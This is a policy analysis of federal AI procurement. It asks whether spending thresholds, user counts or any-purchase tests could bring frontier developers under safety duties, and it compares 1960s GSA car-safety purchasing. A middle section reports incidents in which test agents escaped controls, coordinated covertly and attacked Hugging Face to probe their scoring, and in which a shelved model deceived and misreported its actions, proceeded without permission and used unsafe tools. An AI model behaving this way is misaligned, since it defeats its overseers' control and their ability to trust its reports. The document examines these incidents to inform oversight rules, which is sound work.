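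Fortune's figures work out to an average of about $2.1 million per company at the Pentagon. A few companies surely got much more, but at most six could have received $100 million each, because the total was less than $700 million. A $100 million threshold would therefore have excluded at least 98 percent of the Pentagon's AI contractors in those two years.

Both counts are now old. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* finds that federal AI contracts have grown significantly since then. But growth in the total doesn't show which developers' models the government is buying, and the best-known purchases of frontier models show how hard that is to work out.

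### Awards of $200 million with $2 million committed

In July 2025, the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). Because the ceilings were the same, they couldn't show which company's models were the most capable or the most dangerous.

The government committed very little of this money at first. The Department of Defense's (now also called the Department of War) notice of Anthropic's award listed a ceiling of $200,000,000 and an obligation of $1,999,998, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

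As of March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had still obligated only $2.0 million to OpenAI under the $200 million agreement, according to HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records. It had also moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. There had been some reason to expect faster spending, because the award was originally due to finish in about a year. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with large technology contracts that spread their headline value over many years and depend on options the Pentagon may never use.

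The same record lists the award's potential value as $1,999,999, $1 more than when the Pentagon signed it. The $200 million figure appears only in the text of the original announcement. Under a rule that counts ceilings, OpenAI would be well over a $100 million threshold if officials relied on the announcement, but about $98 million short if they relied on the database. Anthropic's record had the same mismatch in August 2025, when HigherGov last updated its copy. Drafters could avoid this problem by defining the ceiling as the one written in the agreement.

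The database may also be incomplete. The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Later versions of the agreements added work, but the government blacked out the descriptions. A February 27, 2026, amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, which run operations in the field. The Pentagon probably paid more than an extra dollar for all of this. The money may be in a separate agreement, or officials may not have entered it by the end of March.

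### The awards compared with the developers' revenue

Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million of OpenAI's June 2025 award equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company claimed at the time. By September 2026 that revenue had reached nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. If that figure is right, the full award now equals about 0.3 percent of annual recurring revenue, and the $2.0 million that the Pentagon had committed by March equals about 0.003 percent.

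Even these percentages probably overstate the contract's importance. Annual recurring revenue is an estimate of what customers pay in one year, while the $200 million is the most the Pentagon would pay over the whole project.

Anthropic's revenue also grew relative to its canceled $200 million contract. In February 2026, Fortune compared the contract with the company's expected revenue of at least $18 billion for the year, of which it was about 1.1 percent. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion, of which the contract would have been about 0.3 percent.

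A company's federal contracts can stay the same size while its models become far more capable. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The recorded value of its Pentagon award rose by one dollar between June 2025 and the end of March 2026.

### Why contract records leave out so much AI

Each contract in federal records has a code for the kind of product or service bought, but the codes aren't much help in finding AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Pentagon awards are both under DA10, a general code for business software delivered as a service, which could also apply to a payroll program. Researchers can search the written descriptions instead, but then the count depends on the contracting officer's wording. The descriptions of the OpenAI and Anthropic awards refer to "frontier AI", so a search for "artificial intelligence" could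 miss them.

Searching by company name can be just as unhelpful. HigherGov lists one of the $200 million awards under "AIQ Phase LLC" of San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic have records under their own names, so this must be either Google's award or xAI's, and xAI's seems far more likely. A search for payments to xAI would not find it.

Resellers cause a larger gap. When GSA first offered Claude to agencies for $1, they could buy it at that price only through a GSA contract held by Carahsoft, a reseller. Adding up federal payments to Anthropic would therefore miss those sales. GSA also directs buyers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to resellers in *Buy SI*, a price list that uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

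Other purchases are hard to see because the model is bought as part of a larger product. CDAO gave military staff access to the newest generative models through a workspace that runs on Ask Sage software and the Pentagon's own data platforms, including Advana and the Maven Smart System. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, as Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) explains. The charge for the model is then part of a cloud bill.

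Suppose an agency pays a cloud company $30 million a year, including $2 million for using an AI model. A count based on contract descriptions would probably record no AI spending, and a careless count might record all $30 million. The Pentagon's main cloud contracts, signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, have a shared ceiling of $9 billion, which doesn't show how much goes to AI.

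Classified work is the hardest to count. According to Vincent, the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 covered SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They put the companies' AI on classified networks, where some of the most consequential uses will be. By September, The Intercept had received a contract document for only one company's classified deployment, OpenAI's. Officials with clearances could apply a dollar threshold to these agreements, but nobody outside the government could check whether they had applied it correctly.

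A government can keep using an AI system after the contract has ended. The Intercept cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite the defense secretary's ban on the company.

### AI for a dollar or less

The clearest gap between spending and use comes from OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating prices for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced in August that each participating federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) said the deal gave the entire executive branch access "at essentially no cost".

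Six days later, GSA (2025) announced the same price for Claude and also opened the offer to Congress and the courts. GSA then added Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. In September, GSA (2025) announced xAI's Grok at $0.42.

These prices barely depended on the number of people using the products. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that the government's contracted price for ChatGPT was $191 per user a year before the $1 offer. At that price, the government would spend $100 million a year on about 524,000 users, but at $1 per agency its spending would never reach that amount, however many people used ChatGPT.

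FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes a GSA official who said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products, which made them available to about 3.4 million people. If every order had cost $1, the total would have been about $120. If every one of those people had needed a $191 subscription, it would have been about $650 million. The second figure is unrealistic, since agencies wouldn't have paid full price for employees who never opened the product. Even so, at $1 per order, a threshold based on spending would have treated this very wide release as a very small purchase.

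Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* gives the old Claude price as $1 per user, but GSA's announcement gives it as $1 per agency. The discrepancy makes little difference here, because even at $1 per user, covering all 3.4 million people would have cost $3.4 million.

GSA's savings estimates are another indication of how much the threshold would miss. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.6 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). Savings are presumably the difference between the ordinary price and what agencies paid, so most of these products' value at ordinary prices would never appear as spending. However, agencies have an interest in reporting large savings, and the ordinary price of software sold in bulk is debatable.

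Low introductory prices would also delay the point at which a dollar threshold applies. Tillipman said at a webinar, as FedScoop reported, that most people stay with a tool because moving is such a pain, and she has argued that the government's bargaining power won't survive the renewal of these deals. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long included a warning about sellers that bid below cost and expect to recover the money later. Under a dollar threshold, the seller would owe no safety duties during the cheap first year. The duties would begin only once agencies were paying more and found it harder to leave, so agencies would be in a poor position if the seller refused to accept them.

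### Paying by the token

In 2026, GSA began replacing the $1 offers with discounts on use. Under the new agreements, agencies pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. ChatGPT was the first product to switch, on October 1, with a 50 percent discount for 27 months. GSA set no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment.

The end date of the $1 Claude deal moved from August 10 to September 30 and then to October 31. On October 27, GSA and Anthropic announced its replacement, a 40 percent discount on tokens. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the new deal requires no minimum purchase.

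| Product | Price in the 2025 offer | GSA's price list, November 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% discount on tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% discount on tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Some nominal prices are therefore still in effect. GSA also lists a product from Perplexity, an AI search company, at $0.25 per agency until March 2027.

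Token prices bring spending much closer to use. Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion. If that estimate is simply 40 percent of the full price, the full price would be $2.5 billion and governments would pay $1.5 billion:

0.4 × full price = $1 billion, so full price = $2.5 billion and payment = 0.6 × $2.5 billion = $1.5 billion

The $1.5 billion estimate comes from the company, and the discount is also open to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. But if federal agencies accounted for only a tenth of that amount, they would still spend $150 million. A government-wide $100 million threshold that did not cover Claude in 2025 could easily cover it by 2028, mostly because the pricing changed. S. 5601 might still not cover it, since the bill counts only Pentagon contracts.

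Discounts still distort the comparison between developers. An agency that spends $100 million gets OpenAI tokens that would cost $200 million at full price, or Anthropic tokens that would cost about $167 million. A developer could also stay under a threshold by offering a deeper discount, and the government would have trouble objecting to a lower price.

The value of a token agreement is also hard to know when an agency signs it. With no minimum purchase, the seller might earn nothing or several hundred million dollars. According to The Vanguard USA, the research firm Gartner warned that costs are hard to predict because vendors aren't transparent about how they calculate and bill tokens. Forrester, another research firm, noted that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. Suppose government spending on one model is $70 million by August, and a single agency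 then uses it to rewrite its old software. The total might pass $100 million in November, and the developer would take on safety duties because of a decision by an agency it had never dealt with.

### Which companies would a $100 million threshold cover?

The table applies a simple government-wide threshold to AI contracts. It covers models the companies had announced or released by early October 2026. "Committed money" means the obligated amount, and a verdict of "cannot be judged" means public information doesn't settle the matter.

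| Company | Recent strong model | Known federal business | If announced ceilings count | If only committed money counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $200 million Pentagon award; classified-network agreement; ChatGPT at a discount | Clearly covered | Cannot be judged |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | $200 million Pentagon award; classified-network agreement; Gemini at $0.47 per agency | Clearly covered | Cannot be judged |
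| xAI | Grok 4.6 | $200 million Pentagon award; classified-network agreement through SpaceX; Grok at $0.42 per agency | Clearly covered | Cannot be judged |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $200 million Pentagon award, later canceled; Claude at a discount | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Not among the 2025 awards or the classified-network agreements of May 2026 | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
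| Perplexity | Not a leading model developer | Search product at $0.25 per agency | Clearly missed, on this contract | Clearly missed, on this contract |
| Palantir | None of its own | Army agreement worth up to $10 billion | Clearly covered, if its software counts as AI | Very probably covered |
| Oracle | None of its own | Classified-network agreement; part of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud ceiling | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |

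The threshold seems to work well for frontier developers when announced ceilings count, but all three clear results come from one round of awards in which the Pentagon gave every company the same round-number ceiling. If it had set the ceiling at $90 million for the same companies, models and work, those awards would have produced no clear results. When only committed money counts, no frontier developer has a clear result, because the known payments are small and the classified and bundled ones are unknown.

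Anthropic is difficult for a different reason: its agreement was large enough on paper, but the result depends on whether a canceled agreement still counts. The company's standing with the government has also changed repeatedly. In August 2026 a federal court in California struck down one government action against it, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation on September 25, according to Business Today. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. It also signed the new GSA deal that month, and the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it intended to buy Claude without a competition, according to a Nextgov report that The Vanguard USA cites.

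Palantir is an example of the opposite error. The company sells data software, including the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and its products run language models from other developers. In August 2025 the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That ceiling is 50 times OpenAI's, although OpenAI built a model it rates as a Critical cyber risk and Palantir doesn't train frontier models.

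A ranking of federal AI contractors by dollars would tend to put companies that assemble and run large systems at the top, because that work takes a lot of staff and time. Access to a model can cost very little by comparison, even when the model is the most capable part of the system. There are good reasons to regulate a company like Palantir, since its software handles sensitive military data and a failure could affect operations. But duties about testing a model for dangerous capabilities would mostly require it to provide information that only its suppliers have.

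### Counting users

Counting users would have fixed the most obvious problem with the $1 deals. A threshold of 100,000 federal users, for instance, would probably have covered ChatGPT however little agencies paid. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had more than 1 million users across federal, state and local governments.

Drafters would first have to define who counts as a user. The 3.4 million people in GSA's figure had access to AI products, but many may never have used one. Weekly active users are a better measure, but developers hold those numbers and publish them selectively. Anthropic reports that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February 2026, but it doesn't give the starting number, so the current total could be 8,000 or 400,000.

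Counting users is most useful for judging how much the government depends on a product. If a model gives bad advice about tax rules, the damage grows with the number of tax officials who rely on it. According to Vincent, the Pentagon planned to offer its GenAI.mil service to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. An error or a long outage in that service could disrupt a lot of work.

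The amount a government buys is much less useful for finding dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that a federal security team used its Claude Mythos model to find and fix, in about two days, a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical system. Human experts had missed the flaw in a test a month earlier. Nobody appears to have confirmed this account independently. If it is accurate, a handful of people were using a model whose skills would be very valuable to an attacker, and any user threshold high enough to exclude trivial products would also have excluded theirs.

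### Counting queries

Counting queries or tokens would measure how intensively an agency uses a model, and model developers already record tokens for billing. The count would also reveal heavy use by a small team. In a four-week pilot, Utah gave Anthropic's coding tool to 34 state software developers. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of a program and call the model many times for a single request, so a team that size could use more tokens than a much larger office that drafts emails.

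The volume of text depends on the task, and long tasks aren't necessarily risky. If 10,000 employees each ask a chatbot to summarize 20 documents a day, they make 200,000 queries a day, most of them harmless. A military planner who asks five questions about which building to strike adds almost nothing to that total. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same document can produce different token counts on two models.

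Counting queries has the same weakness as counting users. Both measure how much the government uses a model, but a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous even if federal employees rarely use it.

### Counting any purchase at all

The simplest substitute is to ignore the amount and cover any model the government buys. If purchases by any agency counted, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic would all be in scope, including the ones that charge less than a dollar. Nobody would have to choose between ceilings and obligations or value a token agreement in advance. Anthropic's coverage would no longer depend on its dispute with the Pentagon, as long as civilian agencies kept buying Claude.

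The test would need careful wording to deal with resellers and cloud services. If it covered only companies that sign federal contracts, a purchase of Claude through the reseller Carahsoft would bring in Carahsoft and might leave out Anthropic. It would work better if it covered any model that an agency uses under a paid contract, whoever signed it. The agency would then have to find out which models are inside the products it buys, and sellers would have to tell it when they switched models.

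This simplicity makes the scope very wide. A small company that sells one agency a $500 transcription program would owe the same duties as OpenAI, including any tests for dangerous capabilities, and those tests could cost it far more than it earned from the sale. As with GSA's wording, a drafter would need to add a second condition based on the model itself, such as the designation in S. 4656. The purchase would then establish only that the government is a customer, and a sale of Gemini at 47 cents would meet that condition.

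## Which risky AI systems would a purchasing test miss?

A purchasing test would miss models that developers never put on sale. Even a test that counts a 47-cent purchase can't cover a model until an agency buys it, and by then the developer has usually trained it, tested it and put it to work inside the company.

### When a contract first applies

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January. In May it tests the model with some safeguards switched off, so that the results reflect the model's full abilities. From June its own engineers use the model to write code. It releases the model to the public in September, and an agency buys it in December.

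GSA's clause would first cover the model in December. If the agency already had a contract for the developer's chatbot and the new model was due to replace the old one in September, the seller would have to tell the agency in August, because the clause requires 30 days' notice before the LLM changes. In both cases, the main training and first tests would already be over.

Other triggers aren't much earlier. Under S. 5601, a company would file its first reports with its bid, perhaps in October in this example. A June 2026 House amendment from Representative Bynum of Oregon would require a contractor to submit an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", a kind of inventory of the system, before the Pentagon could enter, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that use AI. The Pentagon could learn a lot about a finished model from this inventory, but it would learn nothing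 while the developer was still testing the model.

The late start matters a great deal when the duty is to keep a model under control during tests, because tests can take place before the sale, but it does no harm to a duty to protect government data, since the developer has none until then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around its controls. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test problems.

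METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

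Most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. No agency could have bought the prototype, so a contract clause covering a purchased product could not have applied to it.

A product clause would also have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, even if agencies were using that model at the time. GSA's 72-hour deadline applies to incidents that may affect government data, and OpenAI says the attack had no impact on its customers' data or on how its products worked. The copies in the test also lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, an inspector who tested only the product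 an agency buys would have seen a much safer system than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The proposed House program for tracking AI incidents has a similar limit. It would provide guidance for developing, testing, buying and operating AI systems "within the DOD", according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. A developer's test of its own prototype on its own computers doesn't seem to fit that description.

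### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

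A rule about products sold to the government would never have applied to this model, which OpenAI held back after finding the problems itself. If OpenAI had released the model in ChatGPT, the terms in agencies' contracts would have applied to it. The rule arguably didn't need to cover the unreleased model if the aim is to protect the agencies, but a model can also cause trouble inside the company that built it, as the July attack showed.

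Another incident happened during training on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to work offline got around a block and reached a public chatbot. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It later resumed after cutting off their internet access, and on November 17 it released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agency contract could have covered that version from the day the agency bought it.

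OpenAI made these decisions itself, and it also decided what to tell the government. When it slowed the release of the first Astra model in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers can change their voluntary practices. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

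### Covering the whole company

Drafters could solve much of the timing problem by making any sale to the government trigger a duty that applies to the whole company, including its unreleased models. OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to agencies for $1 in August 2025, so such a duty could have applied to the company about nine months before it started training the research prototype. The duty would also have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

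Two of the defense proposals cover more than the product being purchased. The reporting duties in S. 4656 extend to models that a contractor has trained but not supplied. The guidance in the Jackson amendment, which the House Rules Committee published, would cover sensitive AI systems and their "associated development infrastructure". That phrase fits the July attack well, since the agents escaped through OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the guidance would be voluntary.

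S. 5601 fits the July attack less well because its sponsors were mostly worried about people stealing or sabotaging models, whereas models carried out the July attack. Banks said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats", according to The Vanguard USA. The bill's duty to disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards does fit, but on its 90-day cycle, a company that certified on May 20 would not have to do so again until August 18, five weeks after the attack ended. The 72-hour deadline would apply sooner, but only if someone recognized an acute national security risk.

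The seven-day deadline in S. 4656 for reporting deceptive behavior and similar problems fits better. If the bill had been law and the Secretary of Defense had designated one of the models that OpenAI supplied, how much warning the Pentagon got would have depended on when the seven days began. The table takes its dates from OpenAI's technical report and assumes that each event could have started the seven days.

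| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | Report due | Timing relative to the attack of July 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | One team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | About June 2 | More than five weeks before |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to agents in a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue | July 4 | One week before |
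| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | July 12 | During |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack | July 27 | Two weeks after it ended |

Only the first two dates would have given the Pentagon any warning, and OpenAI's leaders apparently did not see the significance of either. OpenAI says the people in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A duty to report "material" problems would have had the same weakness, because staff won't report a problem they don't think is material. A rule that named specific events, such as any unapproved internet access during a test, would leave less to their judgment.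 The Pentagon would have to read many trivial reports, but it might have learned of this problem in early June.

A report would not have stopped the tests by itself. The Pentagon could have asked questions and, if it didn't like the answers, threatened not to renew a contract. That may be weak pressure on a company with as much private business as OpenAI.

Even so, a duty to report would make outside scrutiny depend less on a developer's invitation. METR's researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI because the company invited them. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the training incidents in May, and could redact nonpublic information. METR praised OpenAI's openness and says the redactions removed nothing important except where the report notes otherwise. It is also concerned that publishing such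 findings might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. A developer with a legal duty to disclose would have less to gain from keeping investigators out.

Drafters would also have to say what counts as the company. A developer could sell to agencies through a subsidiary while the parent company trains the models. Under S. 5601, affiliates' research spending counts in determining whether a contractor is covered, but The Vanguard USA describes the reporting duties as the contractor's. To include unreleased models, a rule would have to bind whichever affiliate trains them.

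A company-wide duty does little about the risks a developer creates before it first seeks a federal contract. If the company in the earlier example had never sought a government contract before October, it would have had no duties while it trained and tested its model. The rule works well for established suppliers such as OpenAI, but a newcomer could have its worst accident before its first bid.

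### Open-weight models

OpenAI expects many models from other developers, "including open-source ones", to soon match the capabilities of the models in the July attack. Its summary of the incident gives no date or evidence for this forecast, and OpenAI competes with companies that publish their models. If the forecast is right, though, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills and run it without the monitoring that OpenAI has been adding since July.

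For these models, a contract usually comes too late, because a developer can't recall the weights once people have copied them. An agency that pays a cloud company to host the model can impose terms on the hosted copy, but those terms don't affect a criminal's copy. Drafters could extend the rule to any model the government uses, even if nobody pays for it, so that it also covered an agency's free download. But most of the new duties would then fall on the agency, because the developer still wouldn't have agreed to anything.

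A company-wide duty helps if the developer also sells something to the government. Nvidia, for example, has one of the Pentagon's classified-network agreements, so a rule could require it to test every open-weight model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it, including models that no agency had ordered. The company could then still fix a problem or decide not to publish.

A purchasing test would miss a startup that publishes an equally capable model but has no federal customers. It would also miss someone who downloads Nvidia's model, retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and posts the altered version online. Nvidia's tests might show how easily someone could do this, but the person who did it would have no duties under the standard.

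### Foreign developers

The 2026 defense authorization act's ban on Chinese and other foreign AI also covers systems subject to foreign influence or control, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The ban may keep a compromised model out of a military network, but it also means the Pentagon will normally have no contract with the developer and so no way to impose safety terms on it.

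DeepSeek, one of the banned developers, publishes the weights of its models. The ban covers only what the Pentagon uses and buys, so by itself it doesn't stop a private company or a criminal in the United States from running one. A purchasing test therefore has a perverse effect here, because the rule doesn't cover a developer that the government distrusts too much to buy from.

Making the duty company-wide barely changes this. DeepSeek can't trigger the duty by selling to the Pentagon, except perhaps under one of the act's case-by-case waivers, and it has little reason to bid. Congress could copy Part B of Section 889 and bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek's models anywhere in their business. Fewer American companies would then run them, but DeepSeek still wouldn't have to test its models or report anything, and people with no federal contracts could keep using them. An allied-country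 developer that sells to American agencies is easier to cover because it could lose those contracts.

### Developers that don't sell to the government

A capable developer may have no government contracts because the government has excluded it. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* recounts, for example, that the government moved to terminate some of Anthropic's contracts in their dispute. A rule that also covers companies seeking contracts would keep an excluded developer in scope for as long as it kept bidding. Drafters could also have the duties continue for, say, three years after the last payment, so that the developer would still have to report a dangerous model it trained in the year after losing its contract. The developer would probably object to owing duties to a customer that had ended its contract, but it would have known the terms when it signed.

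Neither of these additions would cover a developer that never sells to the government. Extending safety duties from the product to the whole company covers more of each seller's models, but it can also reduce the number of sellers. Suppose a company expects to earn $3 million a year from federal customers. If safety duties on the product would cost it $1 million a year, selling to them is still worthwhile. If company-wide duties would cost $20 million, the company would do better to sell only to private customers.

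This may not matter much for the largest developers. Several of them offered their products to agencies for a dollar or less, so they evidently wanted federal customers for reasons other than immediate revenue, and they might accept some expensive duties to keep those customers. The duties would be more likely to deter a smaller developer with plenty of private business, or one that knew its tests had gone badly and didn't want to report them. Either could keep training and selling powerful models without facing a purchasing test, unless it or a reseller tried to sell them to the government.

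## Do standards for government purchases spread to products sold to everyone else?

A purchasing rule can affect products outside its scope if sellers find it easier to make one compliant product for all their customers than a separate version for the government. The contract requirement could then become a de facto rule for the whole market. In this way, a duty attached to the systems a government buys could also affect what a seller offers private customers, without imposing a duty on the whole company.

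### The seller's choice

Let G be a company's profit from government sales before it pays to comply with the new standard. The company can leave the government market and earn nothing from it. It can make a separate government version at an extra cost of S, or apply the standard to all its products at an extra cost of A:

leave = 0, separate version = G − S, all products = G − A

The standard spreads only if A is below both S and G. If S is the smallest of the three, the company makes a government version and sells the old product to everyone else. If S and A are both larger than G, the company stops selling to the government.

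A is a net cost that includes sales lost to customers who dislike the change, minus any extra money other customers pay for it. If A is negative, the company would profit from the change even without government customers, so the purchasing rule explains little of the spread.

Suppose an AI developer has a G of $50 million, and a new contract term requires it to test its model for hacking skills and fix what it finds. Doing this once, on the model that all its customers share, costs $12 million. A separate government model would need its own training and updates, which would cost $30 million. If the term instead required separate servers run only by U.S. citizens, complying would cost $8 million for the government's share of the work and $45 million for all customers' work.

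| Contract term | G | S | A | Separate version earns | One version for all earns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and fix the model | $50 million | $30 million | $12 million | $20 million | $38 million | Spreads |
| Separate servers and staff | $50 million | $8 million | $45 million | $42 million | $5 million | Splits |

If G were only $6 million, the company would lose money under either term and do better to leave. This is a real possibility because government AI revenue is small for the largest developers. However, G can also include benefits such as prestige or a good relationship with regulators.

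The costs can be broken down further. Say the design work costs D for either option, and each unit then costs c more to make. The company sells N units in total, n of them to the government, and running a second version costs F:

A = D + cN and S = D + cn + F, so A < S when c(N − n) < F

The left side of the last inequality is the cost of giving the improvement to customers who did not ask for it. A large government share makes the standard more likely to spread by reducing N − n, but a standard can also spread from a very small buyer if c is close to zero.

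### Safety features in government cars

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices prescribed by the General Services Administration (GSA). It covered all three branches of government and the District of Columbia, but exempted vehicles for combat, tactical use and field training.

A 1949 law already allowed GSA to write such specifications. But GSA had asked only for equipment that manufacturers offered as standard or as an option, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024). On June 30, 1965, GSA published 17 standards for 1967 models. The requirements included padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, steering columns that absorbed some of the impact of a crash, and a dual braking system.

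The government was a tiny customer. It bought 60,000 cars a year through GSA, according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, while American factories made about 9.3 million in 1965. That is a share of roughly 0.6 percent. Even so, Time reported that the industry made about half a dozen of the 17 features standard on all models and added an average of $60 to the price. (Time gives the model year as 1966, but the Federal Highway Administration gives it as 1967.)

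Under the model, government sales are unlikely to explain this apparent success by a small buyer. If manufacturers had absorbed the $60 on the 9.24 million cars they sold to everyone else, it would have cost them about $554 million. The government's 60,000 cars would have brought in only $90 million at $1,500 each, the legal price limit for a government sedan in 1968, and G was much smaller still because that figure is revenue. The features could spread only if private buyers paid for them or manufacturers had some other reason to add them.

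Carmakers had reasons besides GSA's list to add safety features. Before GSA published the list, Lewis (1965) wrote in *Report From the Editor* that Chrysler was making rear seat belts standard from April 1965 and that Ford and American Motors would do so on all their 1966 models. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* credited pressure from Congress for General Motors' decision to make six features standard on its 1966 cars, including padded dashboards and sun visors. General Motors added a collapsible steering column and separate front and rear brakes to its 1967 models. Both resemble items on GSA's list, but Time described the pressure as coming from the government in general.

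State laws mattered too. By the 1966 model year, about 30 states required front seat belts, according to a 1976 review of the federal car standards by GAO, Congress's audit agency. These laws applied to cars sold to the public. A manufacturer that had to install belts for buyers in 30 states would save little by leaving them out in the other 20.

Manufacturers also had reason to expect a federal law. A Senate subcommittee began hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, three months before GSA's list appeared. That November, Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car design for many deaths. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how General Motors then had private investigators look into Nader's life, which made headlines and helped supporters of the vehicle safety bill. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 in June 1966, the House passed its version 317 to 0 in August,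 and President Johnson signed the act on September 9.

Under the 1964 law, GSA's standards for government purchases became binding on September 28, 1966, one year and 90 days after they were published. The general law came 19 days before that. Manufacturers design cars well in advance, so GSA's list could have influenced them earlier, but Congress had no results from the purchasing rule when it voted.

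The purchasing rule was more useful as a draft for the mandatory standards. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that the 1966 act gave officials until January 31, 1967, less than five months, to issue standards for all 1968 models. They could not have written and tested a full set of rules in that time. GAO found that the first federal standards were essentially adapted from earlier government ones. For example, the new safety agency adopted GSA's standard on fuel leaks and added a requirement for fuel tank connections. GSA had itself drawn on work by the Society of Automotive Engineers and other standards organizations, so manufacturers already knew much of the content. Time described the industry's reaction to the mandatory standards as a "private sense of relief".

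GAO estimated that safety improvements in the 1966 to 1970 models may have saved about 28,230 lives by the end of 1974. It called the figure an approximation because it had applied North Carolina accident data to the whole country. The estimate doesn't separate GSA's influence from that of the states, Congress or the manufacturers. But if GSA's list brought in the mandatory standards even a year sooner, it did a lot of good, whether or not the government's purchases changed manufacturers' production plans.

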